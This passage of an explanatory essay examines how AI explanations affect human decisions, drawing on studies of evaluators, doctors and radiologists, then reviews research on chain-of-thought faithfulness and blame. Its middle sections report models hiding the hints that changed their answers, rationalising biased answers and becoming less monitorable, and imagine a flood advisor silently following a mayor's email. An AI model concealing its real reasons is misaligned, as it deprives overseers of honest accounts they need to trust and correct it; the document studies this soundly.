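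This does not show up in the overall rate of agreement with the AI. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone, puts agreement at roughly 75% in both groups that saw the AI's recommendations, against 54% among evaluators who did not. A manager who looked only at those figures would have thought the rationales made little difference.

Negative rationales may be so effective because it is easy to find fault with an early idea. For example, "There is no evidence that clinics would pay for this" is true of nearly every project that has not yet begun. Such a criticism does little to help an evaluator separate good proposals from bad ones, but it provides a respectable reason to reject a proposal.

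The panel's opinion is a reasonable standard, but nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might give better advice, though it would probably write more persuasive rationales too. A mistaken rejection also does more harm in some jobs than in others. Okoone reports that the researchers see a possible use for rationales in fraud detection, where extra caution may be worthwhile. In a flood, a persuasive argument for keeping people at home would be more dangerous than an equally persuasive one for moving them.

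*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes that the cleanest design for screening is to withhold rationales altogether. On this evidence, that seems right for the evaluator's first decision, but the applicant may still be owed a reason. The platform could hide the rationale until the evaluator has recorded her own view. The same paper suggests having the AI write the strongest case for each idea before anyone scores it, to offset people's tendency to dwell on risks. Evaluators would then read a persuasive argument in favor of every idea, so the platform would have to check that they did not start advancing weak ones.

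### Doctors and the public looking at skin

People who know a subject well might be harder to mislead. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared 623 members of the public with 153 primary care doctors. The public had the easier task of judging whether a photograph showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them.

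Everyone saw the AI's prediction. Some saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations to fit the predictions. The figures below are changes in the public's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's output.

| What came with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
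|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| A heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| A written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. They improved accuracy overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, the explanations would make them less accurate overall than the bare prediction would. An AI that is right 83% of the time overall can be right much less often on an unusual kind of mole, and the person looking at one may not know that it is unusual.

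The explanations rarely described features that were not in the photograph. More often, they applied a genuine medical criterion to an ambiguous mark. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation included the words "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson who checks a slightly irregular mole for asymmetry will find some.

The doctors had to name the disease themselves from a much wider range, and without help their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports improvements of 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation. MIT's own news report, Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes doctors as performing best without an explanation. The averages match this,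 but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that explanations did not make the doctors more accurate.

The AI's wrong predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of resilience. Part of the reason may be that the doctors' accuracy was already low. If a doctor would have named the wrong disease anyway, adopting the AI's equally wrong suggestion does not reduce accuracy. However, medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, so experience probably offered some protection.

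Doctors who read written explanations were also better at judging when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is useful to a doctor who can send a patient to a specialist when she is unsure.

Xu, quoted by Zewe, explains the difference between the two groups. A doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. The flood official has experience of evacuations, but if she knows little about reservoirs, she is a layperson on the question that matters most at two o'clock.

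### Radiologists who saw the reasoning

The best recent result for written reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with a short history and a scan. One group had no AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

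Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. The ranked list brought no significant improvement over having no AI, which is surprising because doctors are trained to compare several possible diagnoses. The list may have hurt them when its first diagnosis was wrong. When both that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists with the list followed that diagnosis 80% of the time, against about 30% in each of the other two AI groups.

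But the groups did not receive equally good advice. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, and GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with the reasoning and 75% without. Some of the radiologists' improvement may therefore have come from GPT-4's better diagnoses. The radiologists still did better with the reasoning in one statistical analysis that allowed for this. In another, limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in every form or wrong in every form, the reasoning made no significant difference. That analysis left few cases in which an effect could appear, so it does not rule one out.

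Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on wrong advice give this little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who had read the reasoning followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who had seen the plain output. The reasoning also did not make them more likely to follow wrong advice, although rationales seem to have had that effect on the evaluators at MIT Solve. The radiologists, who had nearly 14 years' experience on average, could compare each step with the scan, whereas an evaluator has nothing similar for checking a judgement that a proposal lacks promise.

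*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports a smaller gain. Dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, and in one part of the study their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. More experienced dermatologists did not benefit more than others.

### Reasons that are quicker to check than answers

Explanations are most likely to improve decisions when checking the reason takes much less work than finding the answer and shows whether the answer is right. For example, few people can tell at a glance whether 8,051 is a prime number. If an AI says it is not, because 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone with a calculator can confirm this in seconds without trusting the AI.

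Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations had failed in many experiments because they didn't help people check whether the AI was right. A heat map, for example, shows a doctor which parts of an image most influenced the AI, but she still has to diagnose the patient herself to find out whether it was right. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes the same year. Participants had to say which exit a maze led to, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people followed wrong answers less often when the AI also showed its route, since checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze.

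*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied checkable reasons in a more realistic task than solving a maze. The study's AI system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a medical question and cites its sources. The 46 doctors in the study, nearly all qualified dermatologists, first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own.

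The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers. CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated the question thought at least one source supported it, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. It was therefore sensible for doctors to give more weight to well-supported answers.

The trouble came when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

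| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | A source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept her answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

The last figure is 8 cases out of 23, so it is imprecise, but the drop is large. The table also doesn't prove that the sources caused the doctors to switch. A doctor who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read its sources more generously. Every doctor who saw an answer also saw its sources, so the study cannot separate the benefit of the citations from that of the answer.

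Checking a citation verifies less of an AI's answer than following its route through a maze does. Anyone who follows the route to the exit knows that it is right. A doctor who confirms that a textbook recommends a drug for rosacea has not confirmed that the patient has rosacea, or that the patient has no reason to avoid the drug. The check feels complete, but it doesn't cover the most doubtful step, which is whether the textbook's advice fits this patient.

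The flood official could have either experience. If the advisor's reasons include "the bridge is open", she can call the road crew and may find that the recommended route is impossible. If the crew confirms that the bridge is open, she has learned only that people could leave by it. She still doesn't know whether the river will rise, so the check should not make her more confident in the forecast.

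### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

A deployer can ask people to judge a case without AI advice instead of helping them evaluate that advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree.

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision.
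4. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without AI advice, breaks the tie.

The team tested the procedure on existing data rather than in a hospital or an office. They used ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, to calculate what would have happened if pairs of participants had worked this way. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during a colonoscopy, spotting faked videos and predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. The procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 on average.

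People are reluctant to change an answer they have already given, and the second person has not given one. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Person who receives the AI's advice | Independent tie-breaker |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI right: chooses the AI's answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejects the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

So the tie-breakers were much better at recognising good answers and much worse at rejecting bad ones. As in the invented example of the official with explanations, this improved accuracy because the AI was usually right, here in 77% of cases. If the AI's errors were far more harmful than the errors it prevented, the procedure could do more harm overall while still improving accuracy.

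Four of the data sets included people who received explanations, in 16 variations. The procedure was more accurate than these people in 11 variations, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51.1% of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance. In a group of expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve accuracy over ordinary AI advice, but the procedure raised it by 3 percentage points.

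If everyone's errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is easy to calculate. Let h be the accuracy of each person and m the accuracy of the AI. The decision is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

accuracy = h·m + h·(1 − m)·h + (1 − h)·m·h.

If officials are right 80% of the time and the advisor is right 90% of the time, this gives 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144, or 92.8%, which is better than either could do alone. If officials are right 75% of the time, it gives exactly 90%, so the authority would gain nothing over following the advisor. In practice, people and AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so their errors are not independent and the true benefit is usually smaller.

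The procedure would fail the flood official when she most needs the advisor. She sees a normal gauge reading and judges that the town is safe, while the advisor uses reservoir data and recommends evacuation. A second official, who also lacks the reservoir data, looks at the same gauge and breaks the tie in favour of staying. The procedure suits radiologists who look at the same scan as the AI better than officials who have less information than it does, unless the second official is given the reservoir data too.

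It also needs more staff, because between 22% and 49% of cases in the ten data sets went to a second person. A hospital could reserve its most experienced doctors for these disputed cases. The extra staffing helps accountability in a way that explanations may not, because whatever the final decision is, at least one person reached it without the AI and can give an inquiry her own reasons for it.

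A cheaper version uses one person, who records her own judgement, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. Xu and colleagues recommend this order for doctors. In their experiment, showing written explanations before doctors had made up their minds raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. They call this clear evidence for letting people judge first. That slightly overstates the result, because the order made no difference to accuracy by the end of the task. People who commit first may also cling to their answer, as the 34% in the table suggests. The written record of their first judgement would still help an inquiry establish what the AI had changed.

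### Evidence or a warning, without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that an AI system should present the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the proposal and found no significant improvement in people's decisions. Participants made little use of the evidence and seemed to think in much the same way as people with an ordinary AI advisor.

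A warning requires less reading than an explanation. Chess is a convenient example because a strong program can calculate how much each move is worth. In many positions, several moves are about equally good, so a player loses little by choosing quickly. In a few, only one move wins, and a program could mark those positions with a warning.

1. It estimates the value of every legal move.
2. It compares the best move with the alternatives.
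3. If the difference is large, it tells the player that the position is critical, but not which move to make.
4. The player spends more time on that position and chooses for herself.

A player whose program only warns her that a position is critical cannot copy a bad move from it, and she can explain the move she makes. The program can still be wrong about which positions are critical. A false alarm wastes time that she may need later. A missed warning may be worse, since a player who is used to warnings could assume that without one she can move quickly. The warning is also of little use to a beginner who would not find the winning move even in an hour.

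For the flood official, the equivalent would be an alert at two o'clock that conditions have changed and the next hour matters. The alert would get her to look beyond the gauge at the bridge, whereas she might dismiss an unexplained order to evacuate as a malfunction. But unlike a chess player, who can see the whole board, she would have to use part of that hour to work out for herself that the danger was at the reservoir.

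## Can an AI agent give its real reasons?

Language models can write plausible explanations for almost anything, but these may not match how the model reached its answer, even for simple arithmetic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe how researchers traced what happened inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined calculation with remembered patterns, such as adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and didn't mention the remembered patterns.

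Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision, even if it omits unimportant details. Suppose the flood advisor justifies an evacuation by pointing to a nearly full reservoir, but would have recommended it anyway because it had read an email from the mayor asking for one. The official could phone the dam, confirm the level and trust the advice more, without learning that the advisor had only repeated the mayor's opinion.

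### Which inputs mattered

Programs called LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input mattered to a particular result. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result.

| What the advisor has | Chance of a flood |
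|---|---:|
| Neither reading | 10% |
| Reservoir level only | 50% |
| Rainfall only | 20% |
| Both | 80% |

The reservoir level adds 40 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes after the rainfall. Rainfall adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. Their Shapley values are therefore

reservoir level = ½ × (50 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 20) = 50 points

rainfall = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 50) = 20 points.

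Together they account for the whole rise from 10% to 80%. But the scores don't show how the inputs combine. Another advisor might estimate 60% from the reservoir level alone, 30% from rainfall alone and 80% from both, and its Shapley values would also be 50 and 20. If the rain gauge turned out to be broken, the first advisor's estimate from the reservoir level alone would be 50% and the second's would be 60%. The official could not have predicted that difference from the scores.

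Most systems cannot run with missing data, so the program replaces each input it leaves out with a typical value, and the scores also depend on which value it uses. With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations, so the program has to estimate the scores from a sample. An AI agent that has read several long documents has thousands of words as inputs, and the official would learn very little from a score for each word.

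### What would have changed the answer

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program alters the inputs, reruns the system and looks for the smallest alteration that changes the recommendation. It might find that the system would not have recommended evacuation if the reservoir had been 30 centimetres lower. A written rationale may not be true of the system, but this explanation is, because the program ran the system with the lower level and got a different recommendation.

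However, the search often finds several such changes. Twelve millimetres less rain might have had the same effect, and there is no obvious way to decide whether that is a smaller change than a 30-centimetre change in the reservoir's level. Some changes are also unrealistic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which deals with medical uses of language models, warns that an explanation may be no use to doctors if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive alteration. Even a realistic counterfactual shows only where the advisor's recommendation changes, without explaining why it changes there.

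Asking a language model what would have changed its answer would be quicker, but *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that the replies are unreliable. Unless asked for a small change, models name changes so large that the answer would obviously be different. An official learns nothing, for example, from hearing that the model would not have recommended evacuation if the reservoir had been empty. When models name smaller changes, those changes are less likely to alter the answer.

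### Asking for the reasons in words

If a developer asks a language model to justify an answer it has already given, the justification cannot have influenced that answer, because the model wrote it afterwards. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that if people get a system that does not reason in text to write out a chain of reasoning, that chain plays no role in how the system works.

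Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each new word depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but it may not. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer at once. If the answer stays the same however early the cut comes, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest. Barez and colleagues also describe models that make a mistake in their reasoning and later correct it without saying so. A model might calculate that the long side of a triangle is 16, then add up the sides using the correct length of 13, which must have come from somewhere other than the written steps.

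Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as if it were faithful. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought. About 22% relied on the written reasoning to show how a model works or that it is safe, as did 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. These figures are approximate because a language model did the classifying.

### Planting a hint

The faithfulness of a model's explanation is hard to measure because researchers usually can't see the model's real reasons. They get around this by adding an influence themselves and checking whether it appears in the explanation.

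1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. If the model switches to B, they count the hint as having changed its answer.
4. They work out how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now obsolete, a series of example questions whose correct answers were always in the same position. The models then often chose the answer in that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever answer they had chosen.

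*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models that reason at length before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so an official should not treat length as a sign that an explanation is candid.

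*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download and found that they varied widely in how often their reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Across 10,276 such cases, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. Larger models were not consistently better. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The 36% figure is a bad sign for AI agents, because they build on their own earlier conclusions at every step.

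In a rougher keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but they may just be writing short answers, as their developers trained them to. Either way, an official who reads only the final recommendation would miss most of these admissions, so the deployer should at least keep the reasoning for investigators.

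These percentages depend heavily on how faithfulness is measured. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and rated 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of the reasoning as faithful. The strictest method required the model to present the hint as a reason for its answer, whereas the simplest required only a mention of it. One model ranked first under one method and seventh under another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% under the strictest method, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study, but Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed in the meantime. The higher score is therefore not good evidence that models have become more faithful.

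Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including some of the year's leading ones. They measured how much more often a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint than it gave that answer when there was no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation to use, it was close to zero in most models. One explanation is that models can't do a hard calculation without writing it out. Another, which the experiment can't rule out, is that models are less likely to follow a hint once they have to reason about it.

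If the first explanation is right, an advisor's written reasoning may be fairly informative about how it worked out when the water would reach the town, since that takes many steps. The mayor's email is more like a simple hint that the advisor could follow without any calculation, so the email could easily be missing from the reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests are too harsh and that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no readable explanation can include every influence. It is right that an omission doesn't always make an account false. But the official needs to know about any influence that would change what she does, and learning that the advice came from the mayor would do that.

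### Contradictions without a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions, because real users do not usually plant hints. The researchers asked models 4,834 pairs of questions that reversed each other, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself.

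Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the team asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered "no". When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it often argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and again answered "no". Each argument looks reasonable on its own. The model seems to have been biased towards "no" and produced an argument to fit, although the wording of the question may also have changed which facts it recalled.

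Arcuschin and colleagues found such patterns in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on this test but acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in Anthropic's test. Consistent answers do not show that a model's explanation includes every influence on them, so a deployer should not rely on a single faithfulness score.

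Deployers also cannot assume that the problem will disappear as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that an observer could learn less about its behaviour from its reasoning.

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal activity directly, as they did for 36 + 59. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools for this. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a record of another model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools often picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever showed that one caused the other. They had worked in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something,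 so they may be useful for other purposes. On this evidence, a flood authority can't yet count on them to reveal why its advisor recommended an evacuation.

### Sources that the official can check

The official may not need the advisor's real reasons if the advisor cites a source that gives her good reasons of her own, such as a bulletin from the dam operator warning that the reservoir will overflow by five o'clock. She could defend her decision with the bulletin even if it had not influenced the advisor.

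However, an advisor that cites only the evidence in favour of evacuation could leave out an equally reliable report that the dam operator has opened a relief channel. The cited source may also be poor. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that language models judging sources responded to methodical-sounding language, but treated sources with impossible statistics almost exactly like those with valid ones. Reasoning before they answered did not help. The flood authority could reduce this risk by approving a list of sources in advance, such as the dam operator and the weather service, and having the advisor mark anything from elsewhere.

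### A record that the model does not write

A provenance record shows what the agent looked at, including evidence it did not cite. A language model cannot open a web page or query a gauge by itself. It writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. That software can save a timestamped copy of the request and the result. Part of the flood advisor's record might look like this.

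| Time | What the agent requested | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| 13:52 | Road closures near the town | No closures; list last updated at 12:00 |
| 13:53 | Latest reservoir level | Reading from 06:10 |
| 13:55 | A flood forecast based on that level | 70% chance of flooding by 20:00 |
| 13:57 | Unread messages about the town | Email from the mayor asking for an evacuation |

The software should write this record, because a model's own summary of its steps would be another written rationale. The software needs to save the text the agent received as well as the web address, since the page may have changed by the time an investigator opens it. It can also add to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so that the codes no longer match if someone alters an entry. The deployer should lodge copies of the codes with an outside body, so that nobody can recalculate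 them all without being detected.

The record is better for ruling out influences than for confirming them. If the one o'clock bridge closure appears nowhere in the advisor's instructions or in anything it received, the advisor cannot have taken it into account. But the advisor may have ignored the mayor's email even if the email is in the record. The official can therefore use the record to find out what the advisor was missing, which is often the most urgent thing to know, but not how it weighed the information it had.

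### Running the case again

To find out whether the email mattered, someone can remove it and run the advisor again. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that runs this kind of experiment on a model. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model was explaining a short piece of code that generates random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used the name "max" for a number that was not the maximum. When the system renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused it. A full investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost one or two dollars.

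The repetition matters because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the flood advisor recommended evacuation in 28 of 30 runs with the mayor's email and in 6 of 30 without it, the email was probably decisive, whatever reasons the advisor gave. The official could answer her question about the bridge the same way, by adding the closure and seeing whether the recommendation changed. The runs can happen in parallel, so she might have the result within minutes if the authority had prepared the test in advance.

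Such tests can also show whether a written rationale changes when the evidence does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests forecasting language models this way, by removing real evidence or adding misleading evidence. If the forecast changes a lot, a faithful rationale should visibly change too.

But changing one thing at a time can miss a cause. If the reservoir level and the mayor's email would each have been enough to produce the recommendation, removing either alone would make no difference, and a tester might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testers can catch such cases by removing items in pairs as well as singly. They also have to guess what to change, but the provenance record helps by listing everything the agent received.

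### When the advisor knows more than the official

An advisor could also be right for reasons that no human expert would recognise. It might have learned that a pattern hydrologists have no name for, across forty gauges, precedes a flood. An accurate explanation might then mean nothing to the official. If the advisor instead cited a familiar reason, such as heavy rain upstream, the official would understand it, but it would be a false account of why the advisor predicted a flood.

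Chess offers some evidence that people can learn from a system that is better than they are. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman standard by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) describes a method for extracting new chess concepts from the system. The researchers gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. They conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people do not yet have but can learn.

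The grandmasters learned from examples, without written explanations from AlphaZero. A flood authority could try something similar in training by showing officials past floods that the advisor predicted and they did not. The officials might eventually learn to recognise the pattern themselves.

But four people is a very small group, and grandmasters are about as well prepared as anyone to learn new chess concepts. A chess program can also supply as many examples as its teachers want, while a river may flood only once in ten years. The method also teaches general concepts through study over time, so it can't help an official who receives a surprising recommendation at two o'clock. If she can't follow the advisor's reasons in time, she has to rely on its record in similar cases. She can still check whether it had information about the bridge, because that takes no special understanding of floods.

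### Human experts also misreport their reasons

The double-standard argument compares AI systems with people, and that comparison should start from how well people report their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 did much the same in Turpin's experiment.

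Human professionals can also give unfaithful explanations of their decisions. Mandeep Dhami reported in 2003 that a simple rule could predict most bail decisions in two London courts. The rule relied on what the prosecution had requested and what the police or an earlier court had decided, although the law required magistrates to consider much more about each defendant. An AI advisor is therefore not necessarily worse than a hydrologist just because its explanation is unfaithful.

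Unlike AI advisors, people usually have to stand by the reasons they give. If a hydrologist recommends evacuation because the reservoir is within a metre of overflowing, his colleagues will expect the same advice the next time it is that full, and he will have to explain any change. So his stated reason helps them predict what he will do, even if it did not fully cause his first recommendation. An AI advisor may switch to a different standard in its next answer, as Gemini did with the river and the salt flat, and nobody will notice unless the developer or deployer tests for it.

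Hidden influences can also spread further with AI. One hydrologist may give too much weight to what mayors want, but a second opinion is useful because the hydrologist in the next valley may not. If fifty flood authorities use the same model, they may all receive advice with the same fault at once.

An inquiry can test whether the mayor's email influenced the AI advisor by running it thirty times without the email, provided that the authority kept the provenance record and the developer kept that version of the model. This is one advantage the advisor has over the hydrologist, who cannot forget the email and decide again.

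## Whom people blame when an AI-advised decision goes wrong

If people drown after the flood official follows or overrides the advisor, the residents will blame someone, whether or not the blame is deserved. Psychologists study such reactions by describing a harmful decision to volunteers and varying one detail, such as whether the advice came from an AI system. The experiments disagree on some points, but most suggest that the person who made the decision gets most of the blame. Some suggest that she gets more if she rejected advice that turned out to be right.

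### Punishing people who took bad advice

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used real money to compare human and AI advice. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while a charity received 40. Most had first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by another person or by GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the possible choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and the person who had made that choice lost three points for every point spent.

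The table shows the average number of points they spent to punish a selfish choice. When the person had received no advice, the average was 5.41.

| What the selfish person had done | Advice from a person | Advice from GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed advice to be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Ignored advice to be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Bad advice partly excused people, and it did so equally whether a person or GPT-4 had written it. The sample was probably large enough to detect a difference of one point. Participants also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the advisor on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the advisor was fully responsible. When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for human advisors and 35.7 for GPT-4. This difference was tiny, and the analysis was exploratory.

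These results give the flood official little reason to fear that people will punish her more for trusting a machine than for trusting a hydrologist. But the people in the experiment knew exactly what their choice would cost the charity, and such selfishness may be judged differently from an official's honest mistake about a river.

### The same act by a person and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a theft from hacked bank accounts. In some versions of the story, a person gave an instruction and an AI system carried it out, and in others they swapped roles. Between 54 and 82 people read each version and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

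| What the person or AI did | Blame if a person did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Told the other to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked because the other said to | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack after being told to make money | 94 | 74 |

People received 20 to 40 points more than an AI system for the same act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that readers saw the AI as less autonomous, since a person can refuse an instruction. In the version closest to an advised decision, an AI tells a person what to do and the person does it. Readers gave that person 87 points and the AI 57. This probably exaggerates how harshly people would judge the flood official, because anyone should refuse to rob a bank, while she would have had good reasons to follow the advice.

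A later version of the story added a developer that had learned in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway. Readers gave the user who ordered the theft 88 points, the developer 78 and the AI 49. When the user had asked only for money and the developer had skipped the tests, readers judged the user significantly less harshly than when the story did not mention a developer. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. People seem to shift blame from one human party to another more readily than from a machine to a human. An official might therefore receive less blame if the inquiry also covers what the developer failed to test.

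Other research suggests that people usually blame developers less. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who reported in 2025 that people consistently viewed doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The results may differ because Carro and Lagnado told their readers exactly what the developer had done wrong. A story about an injured patient naturally includes a doctor, but readers may learn nothing about the developer's decisions unless someone investigates them.

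### Feeling responsible and losing trust

The person making the decision may judge her own responsibility differently. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had a few seconds to choose one of six actions, but for some participants an AI system blocked two, four or five of the actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

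Participants who could choose only one action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because that could not save the drone.

A flood official who can only press "approve" may likewise feel that the decision is not hers. Giving her a second option, even a useless one, might make the decision feel like hers. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices, which an authority could use to make officials feel responsible for outcomes they cannot change. In the experiment, no one else judged the participants, so the public may still blame an official who feels blameless.

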